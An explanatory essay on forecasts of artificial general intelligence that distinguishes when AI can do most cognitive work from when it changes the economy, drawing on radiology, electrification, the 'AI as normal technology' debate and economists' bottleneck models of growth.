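# When AI can do most cognitive work and when the economy changes: two questions in the debate over AGI speed

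## When AI can do the work and when the economy changes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Forecasts of its arrival range from the next year or two to the next century, partly because forecasters disagree about the technology and partly because they answer different questions. Some predict when AI systems will be able to do most cognitive work, while others predict when that ability will have a visible effect on the economy, including national output, employment and the way institutions run. The two dates could be a year or several decades apart, and people who agree on one often disagree on the other.

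Radiology, the specialty of reading X-rays and other medical scans, has already gone through a small version of this. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because he expected AI to do the job better within five to ten years. CheXNet, a model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, came out the next year. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that it beat a panel of board-certified radiologists at that task and that it takes less than a second per scan on one consumer graphics card. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models. Yet American residency programs offered a record 1,208 positions in diagnostic radiology that year, and the average radiologist earned $520,000, over 48 percent more than in 2015. Radiology Business (2026) reported that positions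 rose another 5 percent in 2026, to 1,478, in a count that also includes interventional radiology. According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly.

Mousa gives several reasons why hospitals still hire radiologists. Most AI models look for a single finding in a single type of image, and their accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. The FDA asks for much stronger evidence before software may read scans without a doctor, and malpractice insurers exclude any diagnosis that no physician has reviewed. Interpreting images is also only part of the job, taking up 36 percent of radiologists' time in a 2012 study of three hospitals. Faster reading can also create work. Hospitals switched from film to digital systems in the early 2000s, and the use of imaging per insured American rose by 60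 percent between 2000 and 2008. The data company MedScout adds that reimbursement determines which tools spread, and that hospitals short of radiologists buy AI for extra capacity rather than to replace anyone (*MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook*, Imaging Technology News, 2026).

Slow adoption explains only part of this. An insurer's exclusion clause keeps a hospital from using a model that works, but a model whose score drops 20 points at another hospital does not work yet. General-purpose models also struggle with hard cases. On RadLE 2.0, a 200-case test that rewards correct diagnoses and honest confidence, a panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best of 16 AI models scored 758, The Decoder reported in 2026. So radiologists keep their jobs partly because institutions move slowly and partly because AI cannot yet do the whole job. Much of the wider argument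 about AGI is about how much each of these two causes contributes to a gap like this one.

### From the laboratory to the national accounts

Four terms help to keep the steps apart. *Capability arrival* is the date when AI systems are able to do most cognitive work, whether or not anyone uses them for it. *Deployment* makes a capability available to users in a product. *Diffusion* is the spread of actual productive use, including the changes in habits, organizations and law that this use requires. *Economy-wide impact* is a change large enough to show in national output, productivity, employment or the working of institutions. Each step depends on the one before it, and the time from a capability becoming available to its effect on the economy is the *diffusion lag*. (A developer can skip a step by using its own unreleased models internally.)

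None of the steps guarantees the next, and wide diffusion is weak evidence of benefit. In 1998 the FDA approved software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, and Medicare began to pay for its use in 2001. By 2010 American clinics were using it on about 74 percent of mammograms. But Mousa writes that when researchers examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, they found that the clinics with the software performed 20 percent more biopsies and did not detect more cancer. Medicare dropped the extra payment in 2018.

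Other writers divide the path from AI capability to economic change slightly differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish when a capability first exists, when it is integrated into widely used products and workflows, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use four stages.

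Definitions of AGI refer to different points between AI being able to do the work and the economy changing. OpenAI's founding charter refers to systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level, and one system in one laboratory could meet that description. Such a system could also pass the test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which covers ten human cognitive abilities and on which GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of "economically valuable" tasks, also measures only whether AI can do the work. Its tasks come from the real work of professionals in 44 occupations, across the nine sectors that contribute most to US output, but even a perfect score would not show whether any employer had changed its staffing.

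*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 paper, sets a far more demanding target: human-level systems, including robot bodies, available in large numbers for less than $25 an hour. "Transformative AI" is further along still. Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy defined it in 2016 as AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often quantify this as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, which can be confirmed only once statisticians have measured it.

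Steve Newman (2023), a software engineer, addresses this ambiguity in his essay *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?* He expects no single moment when AGI arrives, unlike the nuclear era, which began with a test explosion in New Mexico at 5:29 a.m. on July 16, 1945. In the lab, AGI may be one disembodied system that fills a whole data center and that its builders barely know how to run. By the time it is in the field, a factory owner can phone for a thousand affordable android workers and have them on Monday. Newman lists ten things that have to improve or happen between these two stages, including cost, the supply of chips and robots, reliability, independence from human help, and adoption.

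Newman uses cost as an example. On the figures he had in 2023, chips delivered about 27 percent more computation per dollar each year, and algorithms became twice as efficient every nine months. Over two years, chips would cut costs by a factor of about 1.6 and algorithms by 6.3, or roughly ten together. At that rate, a human-level system that costs $1,000 an hour, which Newman calls a laboratory curiosity, would take six years to reach $1 an hour, a price he considers profoundly transformative. If costs fell tenfold every year, it would take three.

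Cost is also the easiest item on Newman's list to extrapolate. Chess programs took about thirty years to go from passable amateur play to beating the world champion in 1997, and many industries still relied on fax machines when he wrote. He concludes that the whole process will take years and "probably decades".

Two people may both expect a laboratory to build the first human-level system in 2030, copies to undercut office wages in 2035, and employment statistics to show a clear break in 2045. Asked when AGI will arrive, one could answer 2030 and the other 2045, and neither would be wrong. Sarma and colleagues think this happens regularly, since computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist and economists usually forecast its effects. Even within a single survey of AI researchers, two wordings of the question produced median dates 69 years apart. Two people who both say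 2040 may also disagree widely about the technology, if one means a laboratory demonstration and the other a break in economic growth. But differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### What a change in the economy looks like

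Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year, and GDP growth is the rate at which that total rises after adjusting for inflation. Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per hour worked. Another measure, total factor productivity, compares output with labor and capital together, so it rises when people find better ways to use existing workers and machines.

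A new technology can raise the level of output or its rate of growth. Suppose an economy grows by 2 percent a year, and a new tool makes everyone 10 percent more productive over a decade. Growth runs about one percentage point higher for those ten years and then returns to 2 percent, though the country stays richer. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), electrification and computers followed this pattern. If growth instead rose to 20 percent a year and stayed there, the tenfold acceleration in Karnofsky's sense, output would double in less than four years rather than about 35.

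Economists class electricity, and usually AI, as general-purpose technologies. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) adopt a definition under which such a technology has wide scope for improvement, applies across a broad range of uses, enters many different products and processes, and strongly complements other technologies. This complementarity is the main reason the economic effects are delayed. An electric motor is worth much more in a factory designed around electric motors, which has to be built first.

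The economic historian Paul David made this the standard precedent for slow diffusion in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. Thomas Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, and motors were driving factory machinery soon afterwards. By 1900 motors still supplied less than 5 percent of mechanical drive power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* David and Wright put electricity's share at just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929. Devine (1983) gives a similar figure for 1929, about 78 percent, 45 years after a motor was first used in a factory. Productivity growth picked up last. Total factor productivity in US manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades, then grew by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929.

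Factory owners had good reasons to delay rebuilding for electric power. A steam-powered plant ran its machines from a central engine through heavy shafts and belts, and replacing the building and machines did not pay while they were still serviceable. Many owners added motors to the old arrangement, each turning a shaft for a group of machines. The large gains came from new single-story plants with a motor on every machine, where managers could arrange equipment in the order of the work. Power from utilities became much cheaper after about 1914, and the 1920s were a good time to invest. Industrial wages had also risen by 50 to 70 percent relative to other prices within a decade, as mass immigration from Europe ended. David and Wright therefore do not attribute the gains to electrification alone.

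Sarma and colleagues put the lag between adoption and sector-wide productivity gains at two to four decades for electrification, but they warn against assuming the same for AI. There are good reasons to expect a shorter lag. Software travels over the internet, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sufficiently capable AI might also help organizations adopt it, which electric power could not do. But these reasons mostly concern delivery, and the slow part of electrification was redesigning the factories. The insurance contracts and approval rules in radiology seem to be a redesign problem too, like the factories' old shafts and belts.

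### Four ways to combine the two dates

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects both dates soon and still keeps them apart. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast he described one fast exponential for what models can do and another, downstream of it, for their spread through the economy. He gave roughly even odds that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to three years, and 90 percent that it would exist within ten. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later, or conceivably five, though he doubted it would take that long. (Revenue is only a stand-in for economy-wide impact, but trillions a year would be hard to miss.)

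The lag matters to Amodei's company, Anthropic, because it must order computing power a year or two ahead. Amodei could be right about the technology and still bankrupt the company by misjudging by one year how soon customers will adopt it. If Anthropic bought $1 trillion of computing power a year for the end of 2027, expecting revenue to keep growing tenfold a year, and revenue then came to $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

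His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, called diffusion "cope", an excuse people make when a model cannot do something. Patel argued that companies hire people all the time, and pay them more than $50 trillion a year, although a new employee takes months to learn the job and may turn out badly. An AI system can read a company's files in minutes, and an employer can copy one that works well. If firms still do not hire it, he argued, the most likely explanation is that it lacks something workers have. Patel himself still pays people for text-only tasks, because models do them at about seven out of ten and do not improve with his feedback the way an employee does. He thinks the real capability is a long way off and expects little delay once it exists. Amodei answered that even Claude Code, his company's easily installed programming tool, reaches large enterprises many months after it reaches start-ups,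 because it first has to pass legal and security reviews and be approved by several layers of management. His example shows a lag of months for a product that works, but it leaves open Patel's question of how much of the wider gap is lag.

Newman expects AGI soon but its economic impact much later, although in 2023 he called AGI near without naming a year. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, is the clearest candidate for the remaining combination, late capability and slow impact. AI Frontiers reports that he expects AI to raise US productivity by a total of 0.71 percent over ten years, because work such as nursing and teaching depends on context and has no clear measure of success for a model to learn from. His estimate includes no date for AGI, so his place below is inferred from a forecast too low to fit either early capability or quick effects. "Early" means within a few years of the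 statement. The scenario *AI 2027* would be in the same cell as Amodei.

| | Impact soon after capability | Impact long after capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability early** | Amodei: capability in one to three years, trillions in revenue probably before 2030 | Newman: AGI near in the lab, broad use "probably decades" in coming |
| **Capability late** | Patel: capability a long way off, with little delay after it | Acemoglu: hard tasks resist AI, and productivity gains stay under 1 percent over a decade |

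## The view that impact takes decades even if capability comes fast

Adoption is one of ten things that Newman says have to happen between the lab and the field. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and Sayash Kapoor argue that it accounts for most of the delay. They make this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed economies but took decades to do it. They write that the argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", so it doesn't require a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and they don't give one.

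### From a method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor describe four stages: researchers develop methods, companies build products with them, individuals start to use the products, and organizations and laws adapt. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference give a software example of each stage: large language models, an AI code editor, people making simple apps for themselves, and "extreme personalization", which presumably means software made to fit each user. Developers also learn from how people use a product, so products improve more slowly when people are slow to use them.

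Progress in methods slows when researchers crowd around popular ideas. AI researchers sidelined neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades, though weak hardware also held the technique back. Some knowledge comes only from experiments on people or organizations, such as drug trials. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect societies to let AI developers expand such experiments quickly. They put little weight on these limits because they think benefits and harms come from using AI rather than from inventing it.

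Products take a long time to build when mistakes could have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of what an organization knows is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the process in every industry, and for complex work in each firm.

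Early adoption depends on habits, because people have to find out what a tool is good for, fit it into their work and learn where it goes wrong. A study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. It estimated the gain in labor productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Personal computers, by comparison, had reached only 20 percent of adults three years after the first mass-market model. But a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and these adoption figures don't account for how many hours people used either. Narayanan and Kapoor think generative AI may have spread more slowly than the PC by some measures.

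Adaptation requires changes to the structure of firms, to norms and to law, which no user can make alone. Their historical example is the redesign of factories around electric power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they add the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernizing are obvious. They argue that habits change predictably, but that nobody can say when a stuck institution will reform. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that adaptation to AI had not really started.

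Safety concerns add to the delay in high-stakes work. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, for example to estimate criminal risk or the risk of child maltreatment. Most of these programs use simple statistical methods that are decades old. One reason for caution is that a tool can perform worse in practice than in testing. The hospital software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so its test results partly reflected cases doctors had already recognized.

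The Epic tool did not work, which explains why hospitals are careful. Its failure also makes it a weaker example of slow diffusion, as with the radiology models that lose accuracy at a new hospital.

### Why better models would not remove the delay

Narayanan and Kapoor think many of the limits on AI's impact lie outside AI systems, so even an AI that improved its own design could not overcome them. AI often speeds up work that was not a bottleneck, because earlier technology has already captured many of the available gains. The bottlenecks tend to be law, liability and coordination between organizations.

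Narayanan uses software engineering to illustrate this. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering the product, which includes testing, fitting the code into customers' systems and being accountable for the result. Coding agents speed up only the second part, which he estimates is maybe a third of the work. Suppose a project takes 30 weeks, 10 of them spent on coding. An agent that codes ten times faster than a person cuts the project to 21 weeks. An agent that writes perfect code instantly cuts it to 20, so further progress in coding can save at most one more week.

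But this arithmetic assumes that AI does none of the work in the other 20 weeks. A system that met the usual definitions of AGI could also question customers, draw up the plan and run the tests. The argument for slow impact then has to depend on constraints that other people control, whoever does the work. New medical treatments need clinical trials, which often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years, however quickly a model proposes the compound. Regulation bans some productive uses of AI, often for good reasons. And where people compete, gains can cancel out when everyone gets them. For example, AI makes lawsuits easier to file, which mostly creates more work for lawyers.

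Reliability fits the argument less well. Narayanan's team compared models released by three leading companies over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. To measure reliability, the team tested, among other things, whether an agent gives consistent results, copes with small changes, knows when it has failed and avoids irreversible damage. The difference between accuracy and reliability matters a great deal to an employer. An agent that scores 70 percent may succeed every time at the same 70 percent of tasks, and a company can safely give it those. Or it may fail at any task three times out of ten, and then someone has to check everything it does.

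Narayanan counts reliability among the barriers that no laboratory will solve with its next release. But reliability is a property of the AI system that developers can work on. If unreliable agents keep companies from automating, then part of the delay is due to missing capability, as Patel says, and a better model would shorten it. Narayanan partly supports this view when he suggests that companies with little success at using AI may know something about its practical limits that the AI industry does not.

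### Deployment is not diffusion

People who think AI is spreading at record speed usually point to how many people have access to it. Narayanan and Kapoor object in their guide that this measures deployment. Measuring diffusion requires knowing how many people use a capability, for how long and for what.

They report that in the months before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used a "thinking" model on any given day. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer, and OpenAI had added them to ChatGPT almost a year earlier. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors said they used AI, though this included doctors who used it to transcribe dictated notes. About 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

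They are just as critical of the famous statistic that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months. Charts often compare this with the growth of Facebook or Instagram, which are of little use until one's friends join, or of Netflix, which charged a subscription. Curious people will also try any app that everyone is talking about. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to about 200 million users. Two months is too short for people even to begin the hard parts of diffusion, such as changing how they work.

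Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI feels different from earlier technologies, and they attribute this to instant deployment. People who started using the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper and connections faster. Now a new capability reaches everyone on the same day, and everyone has to decide at once whether to use it, though they usually decide not to. In their view, instant deployment makes diffusion feel dramatically faster but has probably sped it up only slightly.

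The distinction is sound, but the evidence for a long delay is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the use of thinking models increased dramatically with the release of GPT-5, which switches thinking on automatically. They reasonably count this as a success for product design. But fewer than 1 percent of users had chosen these models for almost a year, and this had seemed to reflect people's habits until one change to the product removed most of the obstacle. Some of what looks like slow diffusion may disappear just as fast. The survey of doctors gives a figure for 2024, which is weak evidence of what doctors do with the models of late 2026.

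### Why AGI would not be a milestone

In May 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan applied the argument to AGI itself in *AGI is not a milestone*. Some commentators had just called OpenAI's o3 model a kind of AGI. The two replied that a milestone should be obvious when it is reached and have immediate effects. The atomic bomb, which Newman also contrasts with AGI, met both conditions. Kapoor and Narayanan expect no particular level of AI capability to bring sudden economic effects, and they think people will be able to tell that a system was AGI only in retrospect.

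Kapoor and Narayanan find a flaw in each kind of AGI definition. Some definitions depend on a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands cause and effect, which is very hard to establish. Benchmarks are easier to apply, but a system can pass them and still be of little use. In principle, Kapoor and Narayanan prefer the definition in OpenAI's charter, which refers to economically valuable work, because they care about impact. But they argue that it describes the state of the world rather than a system. For example, whether AI can outperform medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. If so, no system could meet the charter's definition inside a laboratory, and it would be much harder to date the arrival of capability separately from its diffusion.

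They conclude that if a company announced AGI tomorrow, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans. They were also displeased when interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many users. They had never predicted that capabilities would stall, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view.

If the economy changes some decades after AI becomes capable enough, a breakthrough that brings capability forward by ten years should bring the economic change forward too. News about models is therefore irrelevant to the forecast only if a lack of capability is no longer what delays the change. Narayanan said roughly that in his July 2026 keynote. He agreed that AGI is already here in the sense that today's models, with no further improvement, would transform the economy over a couple of decades as people removed the barriers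 to using them.

### What would refute the view

The two describe their forecast as the median outcome but attach no probabilities to it. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much as it did in 2025, and they decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045. The original essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Both predictions can be checked, but they are about what AI can do, and both could be wrong without the diffusion lag being any shorter.

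The slow impact of AI so far is also weak evidence for this view, because Patel would predict it too, from missing capability alone. We can only tell the two explanations apart by seeing how long the economy takes to respond once AI systems can clearly do the work.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept this. Their project HAL, a leaderboard for AI agents, is meant to become an early warning system that shows when agents cross the capability thresholds for large effects in particular fields. They write in the guide that crossing these thresholds would put their claims about non-technological barriers under much more strain. If agents crossed them and AI use then rose from at most 3.5 percent of work hours in 2024 to half by 2030, with output per hour rising to match, the prediction that impact takes decades would be wrong. It would also be wrong if hospitals and courts handed over important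 decisions within a year or two of a model that could make them. If these figures had barely moved ten years after agents crossed the thresholds, that would be meaningful evidence for the view.

Even then people could disagree, because the two call their view as much a prescription as a prediction. They stress that people and institutions can bring about very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*. A fast transformation might therefore show that societies chose badly rather than that the framework was mistaken. In a footnote, they say that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would make them more likely to be wrong. If they are wrong, they expect to be wrong "wholesale."

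### Alexander's objection

Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, answered the essay in 2025 on behalf of the scenario's publisher, the AI Futures Project. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most conservative adopters, and that the most aggressive ones will determine the speed. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay a vendor, connect the software to its systems and train its staff, while a doctor can check a treatment plan by typing it into ChatGPT.

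Alexander cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in one year. In a survey of programmers, 62 percent already used AI to write code. He thinks AI spreads this quickly because it is so general and in some ways like a person. A lawyer can consult it as she would a paralegal, often without her employer's permission, and nobody has to redesign the office first.

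He also argues that *AI 2027* depends mainly on adoption by the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. The companies face little regulation, are very good at using AI and already work with their own latest models. Alexander expects their use of AI to set off an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in capability as AI does AI research. The resulting systems could then help remove other bottlenecks, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

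Narayanan and Kapoor did not reply point by point because they felt that Alexander mostly talked past them, though the two sides have worked on a joint statement of what they agree on. On adoption, they distinguish deployment from diffusion. They argue that the high percentages of doctors or lawyers who use AI reflect a lot of mundane use, and that malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation still discourage doctors from handing over their decisions to AI. On recursive self-improvement, they answer that better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside AI.

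Neither side's figures for doctors settle the matter, because the surveys that found 76 percent and 12 percent probably asked about different things, and neither percentage shows how much of a doctor's work has changed. On the narrower question of national output, Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have the better argument. A few fast adopters hardly affect GDP until they grow very large or their competitors copy them. Software companies may have to copy faster competitors to keep their customers, but courts don't face that pressure because they keep their cases even when they are slow.

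The objection is much stronger for the AI companies' own research, which does not have to wait for courts or hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer it only by doubting that self-improvement would achieve very much, which is a claim about the technology rather than about diffusion. They already make an exception for misuse, pointing out in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organizations to adopt the technology (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026).

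A more recent critic, the blogger theahura (2026), thinks the dispute about speed hardly matters. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura argues that the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI can come to do everything a human can do, but better. If it can, then almost by definition, no jobs will be left for people. This may be right about where the economy ends up, but it leaves open whether the change takes five years or fifty.

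### Changes of position in 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's position has changed most on recursive self-improvement. In 2025 they gave it little space and wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to it. In his keynote, Narayanan defends the framework as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, and he takes seriously the companies pursuing it. He still denies that any achievement in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work, partly because he expects near-term self-improvement to help most with things that are easy to verify, such as speed and efficiency.

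The timescale may also have narrowed slightly. The essay refers to decades, while in the keynote Narayanan several times says "a couple of decades", although he also uses the vaguer "decades" there.

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research organization, with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit AI's impact more. They plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The founders also want to find out which bottlenecks institutions could remove, for instance by making drug testing faster. If the lab succeeds, it would shorten the delay they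 predict.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor promised an in-depth analysis of how fast AI is diffusing, but it does not seem to have appeared. Kapoor and colleagues still list the pace of diffusion among the subjects society needs evidence on.

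## Why some economists expect modest growth from very capable AI

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a long delay because habits, organizations and laws change slowly. Some economists reach a similar forecast by looking at how an economy combines many kinds of work into total output. These economists accept that AI is improving very fast, but they expect growth well below the double-digit rates that some AI company leaders predict.

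The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas (Imas is director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind) call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). They think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, and as evidence they link to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet they consider growth above 10 percent a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and think 4 to 5 percent is a much more reasonable baseline. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that they are not making a forecast. Others expect faster growth or consider it possible. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written of 30 percent and beyond, and Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to expect doublings of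 the economy in the 2030s.

Moll and Imas recommend starting with a future level of income and working back to the growth rate it implies. Someone who expects people to be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting growth of 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent a year would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Those rates assume growth speeds up immediately. If it stayed at today's rate of about 2 percent for five years, a doubling by year 15 would require about 6 percent a year for the remaining ten. This method is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it isn't evidence about AI, because people's sense of how rich they could be in 2041 comes from living in an economy that grows by 2 percent.

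In August 2026 Moll bet money on a related claim. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he and Andrew Ho win $60,000 unless US real GDP per person grows by at least 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033, in which case they pay $240,000 to the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession would not qualify. At these odds, Moll's side of the bet is attractive to anyone who puts the chance of such growth below 20 percent, which is a much weaker view than "extremely unlikely". Moll would also win if growth peaked at 12 percent, although the essay would then have been wrong.

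### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas think economic theory allows explosive growth. In the Solow model, a standard undergraduate model, workers and machines produce output together. If the number of workers is fixed, each extra machine adds less output than the last. AI that replaces workers removes this limit, because adding machines then also adds labor. An extended version of the model produces explosive growth with a few ordinary-looking numbers, but Moll and Imas argue that this result depends on five assumptions all holding.

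For AI to produce more than modest growth, automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy. The barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could slow it, and any jobs that AI still cannot do would limit its reach. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry see how quickly their own work is changing and assume that everyone else's will change as quickly.

For growth to be rapid, people also have to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. Moll and Imas list several things they could spend the money on instead. One is "messy" jobs. *The Work AI Cannot Reach*, an interview from the investment firm William Blair, defines these as tight bundles of relational and cognitive tasks and gives radiology as an example. Another is relational goods, which people value partly because another person provides them. Physical inputs can also be scarce, and AI cannot simply produce more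 land. As everything else becomes more abundant, a larger share of income goes to whatever remains scarce.

### How one slow task limits output

A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the economy consists of two equally important kinds of task. AI can do one of them, in quantity X, and only people can do the other, in quantity L. How much the abundance of X helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between two things when their relative price changes. With an elasticity of 0.5, a 10 percent fall in the relative price of one task raises the relative quantity that people buy by only about 5 percent. Total output is then

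Y = 1 / (0.5/X + 0.5/L)

Both quantities start at 1, so output is also 1. If AI makes X ten times larger, output rises to 1.82. If AI makes X a hundred times larger, output rises to 1.98. However large X becomes, output never exceeds 2, because the human task is a bottleneck. The automated task's share of spending also falls, from half at the start to 9 percent when X is ten times larger.

This assumes that the workers whose jobs AI takes over do nothing else. If they all move to the human task, L doubles and the ceiling rises to 4. The ceiling also depends on how much of the work AI can do. If AI covers tasks with 90 percent of the weight, output can rise tenfold if no workers move and a hundredfold if all the displaced workers do. If AI covers everything, output grows in proportion to X and has no ceiling.

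Automating most cognitive work therefore has a very different economic effect from automating all of it. A system that does half of the work and one that does 90 percent could both meet a loose definition of AGI, but in this example the first can at most double output, while the second can raise it up to tenfold. The last few percent of tasks matter more for output than everything AI learned to do before them, although people forecasting capability may reasonably treat those tasks as a detail.

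A ceiling on the level of output does not determine how fast the economy grows before reaching it. If output doubles over 20 years, it grows about 3.5 percent a year; if it doubles in five, it grows almost 15 percent a year. With the higher ceiling of ten times current output, even a 20-year transition would mean growth of about 12 percent a year. Bottlenecks therefore lead to modest growth only if AI leaves a large part of the work to people or takes over work slowly.

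The result also depends heavily on the elasticity. At an elasticity of 1, a tenfold increase in X would raise output to 3.16, and output would have no ceiling. Economists' estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and the widely used value of 0.5 comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations. It is harder to know how easily an economy could substitute for the last human tasks, because nobody has observed an economy in which machines do almost everything.

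### The weak-link models

Charles Jones of Stanford calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix extremely fast, while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones concludes that growth will accelerate only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains will come later. He still begins a related article by describing AI as probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

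The idea builds on William Baumol's observation that industries with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, showing that growth and capital owners' share of income can both remain steady even when machines do nearly all the work.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) applied the argument to US data and found that, on individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. The main benefit of automation therefore comes from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. According to a summary of their talk at Markus' Academy, a Princeton webinar series, this shift explains around half of past growth. They then used a model fitted to this history to simulate the effects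 of AI.

The results of their simulations vary widely. The Markus' Academy summary describes explosive growth after a 75-year delay. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites results from an early draft in which output is just 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable only after 2100. Yet in the paper's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger, who heard Jones speak, thinks even this is too low and expects at least 30 percent, because he expects automation to happen earlier.

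So an economist can accept weak links without expecting modest growth. The fast scenario has weak links too, and the forecast depends on how soon machines take over the remaining tasks. Historical data can show how quickly earlier machines did this, but each of those machines could do only a few kinds of work, so the data are a much weaker guide to AI that can learn most kinds.

### Buyers, investment and security

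Even an economy that could produce far more needs buyers for the output and firms that invest in producing it. This is the third assumption on Moll and Imas's list. Imas does not seem to think a general collapse in demand is the main danger, since he and the economist Phil Trammell discussed with Patel why it was unlikely. Slow investment is a more ordinary problem. AI needs data centers and power, and a firm that wants to expand around it also needs other equipment.

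Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, raises a different question about demand in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Most economic studies examine how far AI will raise productivity, but few examine what people will want the extra productivity for. She thinks growth comes from meeting unmet human needs, so once a technology has solved a problem cheaply, that problem no longer drives growth.

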